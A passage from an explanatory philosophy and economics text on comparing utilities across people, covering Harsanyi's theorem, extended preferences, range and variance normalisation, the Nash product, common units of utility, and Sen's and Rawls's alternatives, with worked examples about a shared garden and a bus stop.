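Critics also reject some of the conditions. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to requiring society's ranking to follow expected utility. If giving the kidney to Carla and giving it to Dev are equally good, that requirement makes a coin toss between them as good as either, yet many people find the toss fairer. A defender can answer that "Dev gets it after a fair draw" and "Dev gets it by favour" are different outcomes, which society may value differently. People who care about equality for its own sake can also object to Pareto indifference. They may prefer Z, which leaves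 Ana and Ben each with something, to a toss that leaves one of them with nothing, even though Ana and Ben are both indifferent between Z and the toss.

### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Even with the right weights, Harsanyi's sum is a sum of welfare only if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true and utilities derived from gambles measure welfare. Amartya Sen raised this objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark later developed it.

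Suppose welfare has a scale of its own, running from 0 to 100, and everyone is cautious about gambling with it. Each person finds getting 25 for sure as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. Taking utility to be the square root of welfare fits this preference, since the square root of 25 is 5, halfway between 0 and 10. Now compare an outcome in which one of two people has 100 and the other 0 with an outcome in which both have 36. Total welfare is 100 in the unequal outcome and 72 in the equal one, but total utility is 10 and 12 respectively. Harsanyi's equally weighted sum of utilities therefore ranks the equal outcome higher, even though it contains less welfare. If Sen and Weymark are right, Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with a rival to utilitarianism on which a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

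Harsanyi never quite answered Sen's objection. He complained that Sen would use the same formula for choosing policies but refuse to call its terms welfare, which Harsanyi called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi had good reason for failing to grasp Sen's point.

Greaves's argument concerns what "welfare" meant before decision theory existed. Everyone could say that one life was better than another for the person living it, but it is much less clear that "twice as large a gain" had a definite meaning. She gives the example of a team that has to move cubic packages through doorways. They all know what it means for one package to be bigger than another, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, surface area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Physicists faced a similar choice when relativity theory split Newton's "mass" into two quantities, and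 each textbook could choose either one without getting Newton wrong. On Greaves's view, Harsanyi likewise made a vague word precise by tying it to choices between gambles. She thinks he should have said so, but that Sen and Weymark were wrong to suppose he had mistaken one definite quantity for another.

Greaves holds that a new definition of a word such as "welfare" has to keep what was already settled about its meaning. A physicist who defined "the eradication of poverty" as owning a powerful particle accelerator would have changed the subject. She also rejects the view that a word has meaning only if it comes with a procedure for measurement. Her defence holds only if "welfare" was vague in this respect, and she concludes tentatively that it was.

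Bentham measured pleasure partly by its duration, which is a difficulty for Greaves. Two hours of a steady pleasure seem to be twice as much as one hour, whatever gambles anyone would accept, so for a hedonist at least some ratios of welfare are settled without gambles. Greaves's case is stronger for intensity, because "twice as intense" is about as unclear as "twice as big", and stronger still for preference theories. But in the example, anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions and counts the two people's utilities equally must prefer 36 each to 100 and 0, whatever they call the quantity they are adding.

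### Whether anyone can prefer to be someone else

Harsanyi uses extended preferences to supply the weights required by the aggregation theorem. Adler doubts that it makes sense to imagine being someone else in this way. His example is Sue Dean, who was born in 1980 and has to decide whether she would rather be Cleopatra or Shakespeare. Sue could have been rich, or a playwright, and perhaps even a man. But someone born centuries earlier would not have been Sue, so Harsanyi is asking her to rank two impossible situations.

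Adler considers several ways to fix this method. Sue could leave out the traits she cannot have and imagine only the rest. But if a person's memories and experiences are essential to who she is, this removes most of what made Cleopatra's life good or bad. Sue could instead entertain the thought "I am Cleopatra", as an actor does. Adler replies that Sue knows who she is, so the thought is a fiction, and preferences about fictions are a poor guide. For example, she might prefer the story of a drug addict killed at the moment of deciding to quit over the story of a contented accountant. Sue could also imagine having forgotten who she is, but a preference is well-informed only if the person knows who she is.

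Greaves and Lederman answer with a case from the philosopher John Perry, who knows that someone in a supermarket is spilling sugar but doesn't realise that he is the one. He straightens the sack in his cart only when he thinks "I am making a mess". A thought about oneself therefore differs from a thought about a named person, even when they are the same person, and the same is true of preferences. When Sue prefers being Cleopatra to being Shakespeare, she ranks having Cleopatra's place in a possible world above having Shakespeare's place in a possible world. She isn't wishing that Sue Dean and Cleopatra were one woman. She also doesn't need to forget who she is, because people can prefer what they know to be false. For example, a sick woman who knows she will stay sick can still prefer to be well.

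This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence. It also weakens the point about fiction, since Sue's preference is about living the addict's life, not watching it. Adler also worries that a person may prefer one life to another for reasons unrelated to welfare. A man might rather be a hungry dissident than a well-fed informer because he despises informers, without thinking that the dissident is better off. Greaves and Lederman deal with such cases by counting only self-interested preferences, but it is hard to say what self-interest covers when the preference is about being somebody else.

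### Whether everyone would share the same extended preferences

One person may prefer an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, while another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi thought such disagreements would disappear if we described the lives fully enough. People's genes and upbringing produce their tastes in line with psychological laws, so the description of each life should include these causes. He argued that once both people compare lives described this fully, nothing remains to make their preferences differ.

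Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows what goes wrong. Suppose that your preferences between comfort and excitement depend on your age, and that comfort matters more to you as you get older. Writing c for comfort, e for excitement and t for age in years, we can represent your preferences by

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

If we multiply U by 100/t, we get another function:

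V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

At any given age, 100/t is a positive constant, so U and V rank all combinations of comfort and excitement in the same order. Age also changes both rankings in the same way. The table covers a comfortable life, with 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and an exciting life with the amounts reversed. The logarithms are to base 10.

| Age | U, comfortable life | U, exciting life | V, comfortable life | V, exciting life |
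|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 | 9 |
| 80 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

Under both functions, you prefer excitement at 20 and comfort at 80. But for the comfortable life, U rises with age from 1.2 to 1.8, while V falls from 6 to 2.25. Neither the rise in U nor the fall in V shows whether you would rather be 20 or 80, because the functions represent only your preferences about comfort and excitement. Your age affects those preferences, but the example includes no preferences about age itself.

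Harsanyi's argument contains the same mistake on a larger scale. We could in principle write a single function that includes every cause of preference and is the same for everyone. But it would describe a different ranking for each set of causes, and the numbers from one ranking can't be compared with those from another. Broome uses himself as an example. He prefers an academic's life with an academic's tastes to a financial adviser's life with an adviser's tastes, and he expects the adviser to prefer the reverse. He knows that his career has shaped his values, but thinking about that influence doesn't remove it.

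Broome finds a better argument mixed in with this one. If I had all of Carla's characteristics, nothing of me would be left, so how good her life would be for me, or for anyone else who imagines being her, is just how good it is for Carla. If people prefer whatever would be better for them, they should all have the same preference between Carla's life and Dev's. Broome accepts everything except this last step. My preference could at best be evidence that Carla's life is better for Carla than Dev's is for Dev; it can't make that true. He sees no reason why all rational, well-informed people would interpret that evidence the same way, and he doubts that any objective scale completely ranks amounts of knowledge against amounts of wealth. He has no doubt that we can compare people's welfare, but thinks the comparisons must rest on something other than preferences.

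### Three ways to idealise preferences, and their costs

A preference theorist might accept that actual people disagree and still hope to rely on the preferences they would have if they were rational and well informed. Greaves and Lederman argue that this approach faces a trilemma, because each way of defining "rational and well informed" has a serious problem.

Suppose the phrase requires only consistent preferences and knowledge of ordinary facts. Greaves and Lederman describe Olga, who values understanding above money and wants to be an academic, and Neil, who values money above understanding and wants to be a banker. Olga thinks so little of banking that she would prefer an academic career even if she had Neil's tastes, and we can suppose that Neil feels the same way about academic life. They might rank four positions like this, with the best at the top:

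| Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|
| being Neil as an academic | being Olga as a banker |
| being Olga as an academic | being Neil as a banker |
| being Olga as a banker | being Neil as an academic |
| being Neil as a banker | being Olga as an academic |

Olga and Neil would both rather be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker, and both would rather be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic. If welfare depends on extended preferences, welfare comparisons should match those preferences where everyone agrees. They should also match each person's preferences about their own life, so Olga is better off as an academic and Neil as a banker. Together, these comparisons produce a circular ranking, in which Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the academic, who is better off than Olga the academic.

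Harsanyi avoided such circles with his principle of acceptance, under which everyone who imagines being Neil must defer to Neil's own tastes. His impartial observer relied on it when she used Carla's tastes to compare Carla's positions. But Olga can be consistent and have all the ordinary information without deferring. Without the principle, the theory has to override some people's preferences about their own lives, which preference theories are meant to avoid.

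Suppose that a rational and informed person also knows the facts about welfare and never prefers a worse life to a better one. Everyone then defers to Neil about Neil's life, and the circle disappears. But people may still disagree when they compare one person's life with another's. If they do, neither life is better, since otherwise someone would prefer the worse one. In a country of any size, someone will nearly always disagree. If a single rational and informed person thinks education makes a life worse, a life with more education is neither better than nor equal to an otherwise identical life with less. The same is true of health and pleasure, so hardly any two people would be comparable.

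The remaining option is to require that rational preferences match the facts about welfare exactly. Everyone then shares the same extended preferences, as Harsanyi wanted. But what Robert would rationally prefer depends on whether Sarah exists, because he doesn't count as rational unless he agrees with her idealised self. The theory's explanation is also circular. Greaves and Lederman compare it to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, while defining rational people as those who believe the truths of mathematics.

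The trilemma is an objection to extended preferences only when they are used as the foundation of a preference theory. A hedonist can accept all three parts of the trilemma and still imagine being Carla to estimate how much pain she is in.

### Sympathy instead of empathy

Adler's 2014 reconstruction keeps extended preferences but drops the idea of becoming someone else. Sue considers which of Cleopatra's possible lives she would want for Cleopatra if she cared about her as a friend would. This avoids impossible situations in which Sue is Cleopatra, and caring about a person for her own sake screens out many of the irrelevant reasons for preferring one life to another. When Sue compares Cleopatra with Shakespeare, she relies on her judgement about which of them is better off. Adler also accepts that people's rankings will differ, so Broome's objection to a universal ranking doesn't apply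 to his account.

Greaves and Lederman object that a judgement about who is better off is a belief, so Adler has abandoned the attempt to base comparisons on preferences. They also deny that all preferences are beliefs about what is better. If they were, a preference theory would imply that something is better for Bethan because she believes it is. Something isn't good for a person merely because people think it is, although perhaps a person can be cool merely because others think so. The objection is damaging if the aim was to rescue the preference theory. It matters less to an official who wants reasonable comparisons from several caring judges, although she will still want to know what would make a judge's belief correct.

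She also needs a way to combine the judges' rankings when they differ. In their paper on aggregation, Greaves and Lederman discuss a rule from Adler's earlier work, which counts one life as at least as good as another only if everyone ranks it at least as high. The dissenter about education causes the same problem here, because any one person can veto a comparison.

Their main result is that many other rules fail in the same way. They adapt Arrow's theorem to extended preferences and drop his requirement that the final ranking compare every pair of lives. They still require the rule to respect unanimous preferences, treat people alike, avoid inconsistent rankings and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. If people's rational preferences can vary enough, any such rule gives every individual a veto over a large range of comparisons. Using utilities from gambles in place of rankings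 doesn't avoid this result if the rule must still satisfy independence.

Greaves and Lederman therefore advise giving up independence. The council's reason for keeping it, to stop people from manipulating a vote, does not apply here, because nobody is voting on who is better off. They suggest looking for a rule similar to the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the ranking that reverses the fewest pairwise preferences, counted over everyone. That rule handles only rankings, and they do not have a version that handles utilities and would allow unit comparisons.

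The points system from the lorry vote, known as the Borda rule, also violates independence, but they see little reason for a defender of extended preferences to adopt it. If a place in a ranking can measure welfare, a theorist could use everyone's ordinary preferences and assume that everyone would be equally well off with their top option, without asking anybody to imagine being someone else.

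## Putting everyone's preferences on one scale by a fixed rule

A theorist can assume that everyone would be equally well off with their top option without claiming to have discovered this. Suppose that neither Ana's and Ben's preferences nor any other fact settles how many of her units equal one of his. An official still has to choose for both of them, and any choice she makes will imply some exchange rate. She can at least set the rate by a rule that treats everyone alike, much as an election gives each adult one vote without measuring how much each of them cares. Normalisation does this by rescaling everyone's utilities with the same procedure, so that the official can add them.

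*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) distinguishes different reasons for defending such rules. Some people think the rescaled numbers are true, so that Ana's best option really is as good for her as Ben's is for him. Others think there may be a true exchange rate between people's preferences, but that fairness should override it, for example to stop one person with extremely strong preferences from deciding everything. Others think there is no true exchange rate and want only a scale that everyone could accept as even-handed.

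### Three rules

Range normalisation sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. If U is Ana's utility function, her new number for an option x is

(U(x) − U(worst)) / (U(best) − U(worst)).

The subtraction removes the effect of her zero, and the division removes the effect of her unit. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gave its name to the practice of adding these numbers and choosing the option with the highest total. In Ana and Ben's earlier choice between X and Y, Ben's 3 becomes a 1, and the two options tie.

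Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by the standard deviation of those utilities, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. This gives everyone's utilities the same spread, whereas the range rule equalises the distance between each person's highest and lowest utilities. Someone who rates most options about the same and one much higher has a small standard deviation relative to her range, so she has more influence under variance normalisation than under the range rule.

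The Nash product comes from the American mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining in 1950. It starts from a status quo, the outcome if nobody agrees to anything, and multiplies people's gains over it:

(U₁(x) − U₁(status quo)) × (U₂(x) − U₂(status quo)) × ...

If Ben's numbers were ten times as large, every product would be too, and the ranking would stay the same. So no one's utilities need to be rescaled first.

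### A shared garden

Ana and Ben share a garden full of rubble. They can (a) clear it for vegetables, (b) lay a lawn with a tub of herbs in the corner, (c) lay a plain lawn or (d) leave the rubble, which is the status quo. Ana wants vegetables and would get a little use out of the herbs. Ben wants a lawn and doesn't care about the herbs. Their utilities already run from 0 to 1. Ana's standard deviation over the four options is about 0.43 and Ben's is 0.5, so variance normalisation multiplies her utilities by about 2.35 and his by 2.

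| Option | Ana | Ben | Total, range rule | Total, variance rule | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: vegetables | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.35 | 0 |
| b: lawn with herbs | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| c: plain lawn | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| d: rubble | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The range rule favours the lawn with herbs, and the variance rule favours vegetables. The Nash product also favours the lawn with herbs if Ana and Ben must choose one option outright, but a lottery between the two options gives a higher product. If the lottery picks vegetables with probability p and the lawn with herbs otherwise, Ana's expected gain is 0.05 + 0.95p and Ben's is 1 − p. The product is largest when p = 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. Ana's expected gain is then 0.5 and Ben's is about 0.53.

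Each of these answers comes from a rule that treats Ana and Ben alike, so impartiality alone doesn't decide what happens to the garden. Defenders of each rule need another reason to prefer it.

### Reasons for choosing one rule

Dhillon and Mertens argue that to tell whether Ana prefers vegetables to a lawn more strongly than Ben prefers a lawn to vegetables, we have to see how each of them compares those two options with others. A rule that takes strength of preference into account must therefore violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. They weaken that condition, mainly by letting the group's ranking respond to changes in intensity, along with Arrow's other conditions. They prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule for preferences over gambles that satisfies the resulting conditions.

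Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by adding a condition to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which leaves the weights open. They measure the strength of a preference as a difference in the chance of getting one's best option rather than one's worst. Ana finds the lawn with herbs as good as a one-in-twenty chance of vegetables, with rubble otherwise, so her preference for vegetables over that lawn has a strength of 0.95. The added condition is that if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two gambles, and everybody else is indifferent, the gambles are equally good for society. Suppose one gamble is better for Ana by 0.3 and worse for Ben by 0.3. By Harsanyi's theorem, society's gain is 0.3 times Ana's weight minus 0.3 times Ben's. The condition requires this gain to be zero, so the weights are equal. The proof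 also assumes that for each person there is some pair of gambles between which only that person has a preference, which guarantees that such conflicts exist.

Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure of strength is a moral choice. It treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not", and they cite Robbins's view that this assumption rests on ethics. If each person's welfare does have a true numerical measure, they find it implausible that the normalised numbers would match it, but they don't think differences in people's capacities should affect a social decision.

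Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer variance normalisation because they think it gives everyone an equal say. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the problem of finding a common scale is the same. In their example, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a version of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 percent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Under the range rule, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie should tell the truth. They find this conclusion not credible. The absolutist theory gets so much influence because it puts nearly every act at one end of its scale or the other. Ben's preferences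 about the garden are split in the same way, which is why the variance rule helps Ana.

They use geometry to make "equal say" precise. Ana's utilities for two options give a point on a graph with one axis for each option. If she is indifferent, the point lies on the diagonal, and she has no influence on the choice. The further her point is from the diagonal, the more influence she has. However many options there are, her straight-line distance from the diagonal is proportional to the standard deviation of her utilities, so people at equal distances have equal variances. If we instead measure distance only along the axis with the largest gap, equal distances give the range rule. They concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure here.

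They therefore add an argument about voting power. Suppose we know nothing about what the others want, and we give one person slightly more weight. This will sometimes change the decision, always for the better from that person's point of view. Variance normalisation is the only rule under which the expected improvement, measured on the rule's own scale, is the same for everyone. If we count only how often the decision changes, we get a different rule, which equalises the average gap between pairs of options.

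Sen argued in 1970 that fairness doesn't single out one rule. We could set everyone's worst option at 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1, which is just as symmetrical as the range rule. In the garden, this would give Ana about 0.95 for vegetables and Ben 0.5 for each lawn, so vegetables would win. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that Sen's rule gives different influence to two people whose preferences are mirror images of each other, one with a few terrible options and the other with a few wonderful ones. That is a good reason to reject Sen's alternative, but it doesn't help us choose between range and variance, because both give those two people equal influence.

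The evidence for the Nash product includes experiments on what people find fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose the best compromise among three health proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 on an average medical visit, while another saved each group $51. The first has the larger sum ($203 against $153), and the second has a much larger product. When one proposal had the larger sum and another the larger product, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product. But all three groups' gains were in the same unit, such as dollars or days of waiting. The results suggest that people dislike unequal gains when they can compare them, but they don't show that multiplying is a good way to handle utilities that nobody can compare.

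### Options that nobody wants

Suppose a builder tells Ana and Ben that plain lawns are no longer available. Neither minds, since Ana prefers the lawn with herbs and Ben likes both lawns equally. But Ben's utilities over the remaining three options are 0, 1 and 0, which have a smaller standard deviation than before. The variance totals become 2.17 for vegetables and 2.23 for the lawn with herbs, so the decision switches to the lawn with herbs.

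The range rule has the same weakness. Suppose the builder offers to cover the garden in concrete. Ana would rate that the same as rubble, while Ben would hate it, giving it −1 on his old scale. His range doubles, so on his new scale vegetables and rubble get 0.5 and each lawn gets 1. Vegetables now total 1.5 and the lawn with herbs 1.05, so adding an option that nobody would accept has changed the result to vegetables.

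The Nash product doesn't change when an option of this kind appears, as long as the status quo stays the same. But if the garden will be concreted unless Ana and Ben agree, Ben gains 1 from vegetables and 2 from a lawn. The product is then largest when the chance of vegetables is about 0.97, so Ana could benefit from threatening to concrete the garden.

People can also exploit the rules by misreporting what they want. If Ana claims the herbs are worth nothing to her, the range rule produces a tie between vegetables and the two lawns. Drawing one of the three at random gives her an expected utility of 0.35, compared with 0.05 if she is honest. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and avoids a dictator is either immune to lying or independent of irrelevant alternatives.

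Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest a partial remedy: fixing each person's scale once, over all the decisions that might arise, instead of rescaling for each decision. This prevents the recommendations from going round in a circle. If the scales are reset for each decision and there are only two options, both the range rule and the variance rule give everyone who isn't indifferent the same gap between them. Each rule then amounts to a majority vote and can produce the same circle as the three residents' votes on the lorries.

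A permanent scale is much harder to use, because the official has to know where each option falls among everything a person might ever have to choose between. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept this difficulty because they want to say what makes a decision right, not to give a method for making one. An official who needs a method will usually have to base the scale on only the options available to her.

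### Mild preferences and high stakes

Suppose a council has to put a bus stop at one end of a street or the other. Faye would find the north end slightly handier for the bakery. George can't walk far and will lose his job if the stop isn't at the south end. If the council applies either the range rule or the variance rule to this decision alone, Faye's preference counts as much as George's. Applying either rule means assuming that the decision would affect them equally, so the council can't use it to find out whom the decision would affect more.

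A permanent scale gives the right result here. On a scale covering everything that could happen in Faye's life, the walk to the bakery takes up almost no room, while George's job takes up a lot of room on his. The difficulty returns when two people differ in how strongly they care about things in general. If Faye is so placid that the worst life she can think of bothers her only a little, range normalisation still treats the distance between her worst and best lives as equal to George's.

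A defender can say that this is the purpose of the rule. Nobody should have to prove the depth of their feelings to an official, and people who feel things intensely shouldn't win every dispute. This is a good argument for dividing power equally between people who disagree, but it is weaker when one of them is in pain, because it seems callous to refuse to give the pain more weight on the grounds that people without pain should have an equal say.

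Other reference points might avoid some of these results. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the general procedure as giving a "good" option a utility of 1 and a "bad" one a utility of 0, where these are usually the best and worst options. The two reference points could instead be the situations List proposed, plenty and severe deprivation. The placid Faye would still count as gaining as much as George from escaping destitution, but a mild wish would no longer fill the scale just because nothing larger was at stake. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, reports that the philosopher Richard Bradley proposes putting zero at whatever leaves a person indifferent and giving worse things negative numbers. Gandjour replies that a utilitarian needs to know how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss, which a shared zero doesn't show.

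### Hausman's argument against the preference theory

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks the range rule's bad results are a reason to give up the theory that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), he defends the rule as the only correct way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied, then argues that its results can't be comparisons of welfare.

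He begins by taking literally the claim that a utility is only a place in a ranking. If all we have is the order, we can identify the top and the bottom, but we can't compare positions between them. Counting the options above and below an outcome doesn't help, because we can divide up the options in many ways, and once we include gambles there are infinitely many on each side. If we derive utilities from preferences over gambles, we can also compare the distances between outcomes, but on a scale with no top or bottom, every outcome is infinitely far from both ends. We can compare positions only when each person's scale has both a top and a bottom. Then if Ana is 70 percent of the way from her worst outcome to her best and Ben is 40 percent of the way, Ana's preferences are better satisfied.

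Hausman argues that the bottom of Ben's scale can't be lower than the bottom of Ana's. If both are at the bottom, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither can have less satisfied than the other. He also imagines that Ben's preferences change until they are identical to Ana's, while Ben's welfare stays the same. If Ben's bottom had been lower than Ana's, we would have to say that his welfare both had and had not changed. This argument for the range rule doesn't appeal to fairness.

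But the rule's results are hard to accept as comparisons of welfare. Suppose two women have the same health, income and friends, but one can imagine far greater bliss than the other. Her actual life is lower on her own scale, so the rule counts her as worse off. Hausman concludes that the preference theory is at fault. He argues that morality needs comparisons of welfare, and that the preference theory permits only the ones this rule gives. Since those are wrong, welfare must be something other than the satisfaction of preferences. He adds that people compare each other's welfare in everyday life, but that there is little reason to think they are comparing how well their preferences are satisfied.

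Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object that the range rule is clearly not the only one available, since variance normalisation also puts utilities on a common scale. This doesn't answer his argument, which is that only the range rule measures how far up a ranking someone is, whatever other formulas exist. To answer it, a critic has to explain why something else, such as the spread of her utilities, should matter to a person whose welfare consists in getting what she prefers.

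Preference theorists can also discard irrational or uninformed preferences. This would remove some extravagant wishes, and with them some of the strange verdicts about people with vivid imaginations. Hausman accepts that this helps a little, but he thinks the verdicts would remain implausible. Theorists can instead say that desires have a strength of their own, perhaps in the brain, so that satisfying a strong one does more good. Most people seem to mean this when they call a preference strong. But theorists who say this give up the idea that utility is only a position in a ranking, so they accept Hausman's point about the view he attacks.

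Someone who defends normalisation without claiming that it measures welfare can accept the whole argument. Karni and Weymark can agree that the woman with the vivid imagination is as well off as the other, and still count the two equally when their wishes conflict. But such a defender can't cite the totals as evidence about whom a decision affects more.

### A unit that everyone shares

Preferences may still limit the choice of scale more than Sen supposed. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for something that could let us compare different people's utilities, as the glass of water lets us compare two thermometers. Suppose that an extra pound always raises the utility of each member of a group by 1, whatever else they have. A utility difference of 5 then represents the value of five pounds for everyone in the group. The pound exists independently of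 anyone's preferences, so it can serve as a common measure.

They generalise the pound to what they call a virtual commodity, which need not be a physical thing. It is a procedure for changing outcomes. Write φₜ(x) for the outcome that results from adding t units of the commodity to outcome x. Adding zero units must change nothing, and adding t units and then s more must have the same result as adding t + s at once. The commodity is a unit for a person's utility function u if

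u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every outcome x and every amount t that can be added. Caradonna and Raines call a set of utilities comparable when one commodity is a unit for all of them.

We can test whether a set of utilities is comparable, because at each outcome there must be some small change that raises everyone's utility at the same rate. (With a technical condition on how the utilities vary, this is also enough.) If Ana and Ben are dividing a fixed sum of money and each cares only about their own share, every change that helps one hurts the other, so they have no common unit. Two people with identical preferences also have no common unit if, for example, one person's utilities are the cube of the other's.

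In the garden example, a common unit can be a shift of probability from one option to others. If we move all the probability from rubble to the lawn with herbs, Ana gains 0.05 and Ben gains 1. If we count that shift as one unit for each of them, we divide Ana's numbers by 0.05, so vegetables are worth 20 to her and win by 20 to 2. Suppose the unit is instead a shift from rubble to a 90 percent chance of vegetables and a 10 percent chance of the lawn with herbs. Ana gains 0.905 from that shift and Ben gains 0.1, so his value for a lawn rises from 1 to 10, and the lawn with herbs wins easily. Whoever gains less from the chosen unit gets larger numbers, and so more weight.

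Caradonna and Raines use the same reasoning to connect the familiar rules. They consider gambles over a list of money prizes and people who all prefer more money to less but may have different attitudes to risk.

- If the unit is a shift of probability in any direction that everybody welcomes, the comparable utilities are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and adding them gives Harsanyi's weighted sum. The weights depend on the direction.
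- If the shift is from the lowest prize to the highest, it takes everyone from their worst outcome to their best, and the sum is relative utilitarianism.
- If the unit takes probability from the lowest prize and spreads it over the whole gamble in proportion, it multiplies everyone's gain over the lowest prize by the same factor. The logarithm of each person's gain therefore rises by the same amount. Adding logarithms ranks gambles in the same order as multiplying the gains, which is the Nash product with the lowest prize as the status quo.

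Caradonna and Raines prove that, when people's preferences are varied enough, the only other possible units are mixtures of a shift and a proportional stretch. This rules out adding, for example, the square roots of everyone's normalised utilities. It also gives a reason for adding von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities that doesn't depend on Bernoulli's hypothesis, since they don't claim that the numbers measure anyone's experience. They show only that a planner can consistently treat the numbers as amounts of one thing.

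They also explain why such a planner should add up people's utilities. Suppose she uses only the comparisons of differences that the common unit allows, treats everyone alike, prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, and ranks two options only by people's utilities for those two. She must then rank options by total utility. The last requirement is a form of independence, which the range rule violates. She can meet it because the unit, which depends on the other options, is already fixed when she starts adding.

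But she still has to choose the unit. In the garden, every pair of positive weights for Ana and Ben comes from some shift of probability, so the theory permits every verdict that Harsanyi's theorem did. Fewer combinations of weights are possible in a large and varied group, because a single shift has to set everyone's weight. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that different units generally produce different social rankings and that a planner needs economic or moral reasons to choose one unit over another.

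In an example from Caradonna and Raines, the choice of scale reverses which of two taxes a government should prefer. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and the richest spends 80 percent of its income on a good that the others buy less of. The government can raise the same revenue by taxing that good or the other one. One method converts each household's utility into money at fixed prices and adds up the losses, which come to 1.55 for the tax on the rich household's favourite good and 1.31 for the tax on the other good. Caradonna and Raines show that these money amounts have no common unit. They use a proportional increase in everything a household consumes as the unit, and the losses become 0.65 and 0.88, so the government should tax the rich household's favourite good. On their scale, losing 1 percent of its consumption is as bad for the rich household as for a poor one, although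 the rich household loses twice as much money. Other common units would fit the same three sets of preferences, so the government needs a reason for counting percentages.

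## Comparing what people are able to do and be

Every rule for choosing a scale starts from people's preferences, and some philosophers think this is a mistake. They argue that even if we knew the true exchange rate between Ana's utilities and Ben's, an official shouldn't use it to decide what she owes each of them, because how badly a person wants something is a poor guide to how strong a claim that person has on others. They think the official should instead compare what people have, or what they are able to do with it.

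### Expensive tastes and adaptive preferences

Sen first proposed comparing capabilities in a lecture, *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979). He describes people who must be "deluged in champagne and buried in caviar" before they are as satisfied as others are with a sandwich and a beer. A government that tried to make everyone equally satisfied would have to pay for the champagne. Comparing how strongly people want things raises a similar problem. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Strangers have more reason to help him eat than to help him build the monument, even though he wants the monument more.

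Rawls held that people are responsible for their own ends, so someone with expensive tastes should adjust them to fit a fair share of resources rather than ask for more. Critics reply that nobody chooses the tastes they grew up with. That is often true, but people can limit what they ask of others without changing what they enjoy, and Rawls's argument may require only that.

The opposite problem arises when people learn to want little. Philosophers call preferences that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances "adaptive preferences". Sen describes a disabled man who is as satisfied as his neighbours, perhaps because he is cheerful by nature, or hopes for little, or expects a reward in the afterlife. If the government helps only people with low utility, he gets nothing, though he still can't get about. Normalising his utilities wouldn't help, because if he can't imagine a better life, he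 is already near the top of his own scale.

Sen's argument doesn't depend on assuming that disabled people must be unhappy. Many disabled people object to that assumption, and it can seem patronising to set aside a contented person's view of his own life. The man may be right that he is happy, and Sen claims only that his need to get about doesn't disappear because he bears it well. Both arguments would stand even if someone found a way to compare utilities, since they concern what people can fairly ask of one another.

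### Primary goods

Rawls proposed comparing people's shares of what he called primary goods, which every rational person presumably wants, whatever else they want. They include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and "the social bases of self-respect". Officials can check most of these without knowing what anyone thinks or feels, and without judging whether an academic's life is better than a banker's. Rawls applied maximin to the worst-off group's share of these goods, not to its welfare. He gave basic liberties priority, so no amount of money could make up for losing them.

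Sen objects that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Suppose we divide £100 between the disabled man and a neighbour who can walk. The neighbour's utility is the square root of his income, and the disabled man gets half as much utility from the same income. The table shows each man's share under four approaches.

| Approach | Disabled man | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | £20 | £80 |
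| Highest minimum utility | £80 | £20 |
| Highest minimum utility, if a cheerful temperament adds 3.5 to his utility | about £50 | about £50 |
| Equal primary goods | £50 | £50 |

Maximising total utility gives the disabled man less money because he is worse at turning it into utility, so his disability disadvantages him twice. Cheerfulness doesn't change this, since it adds the same amount of utility at every income. Maximising the lowest utility helps him only while he is unhappy. Rawls's approach gives him the same as his neighbour in every case. Sen argues that if the man still has a claim to extra help when he is cheerful, none of these approaches can explain why.

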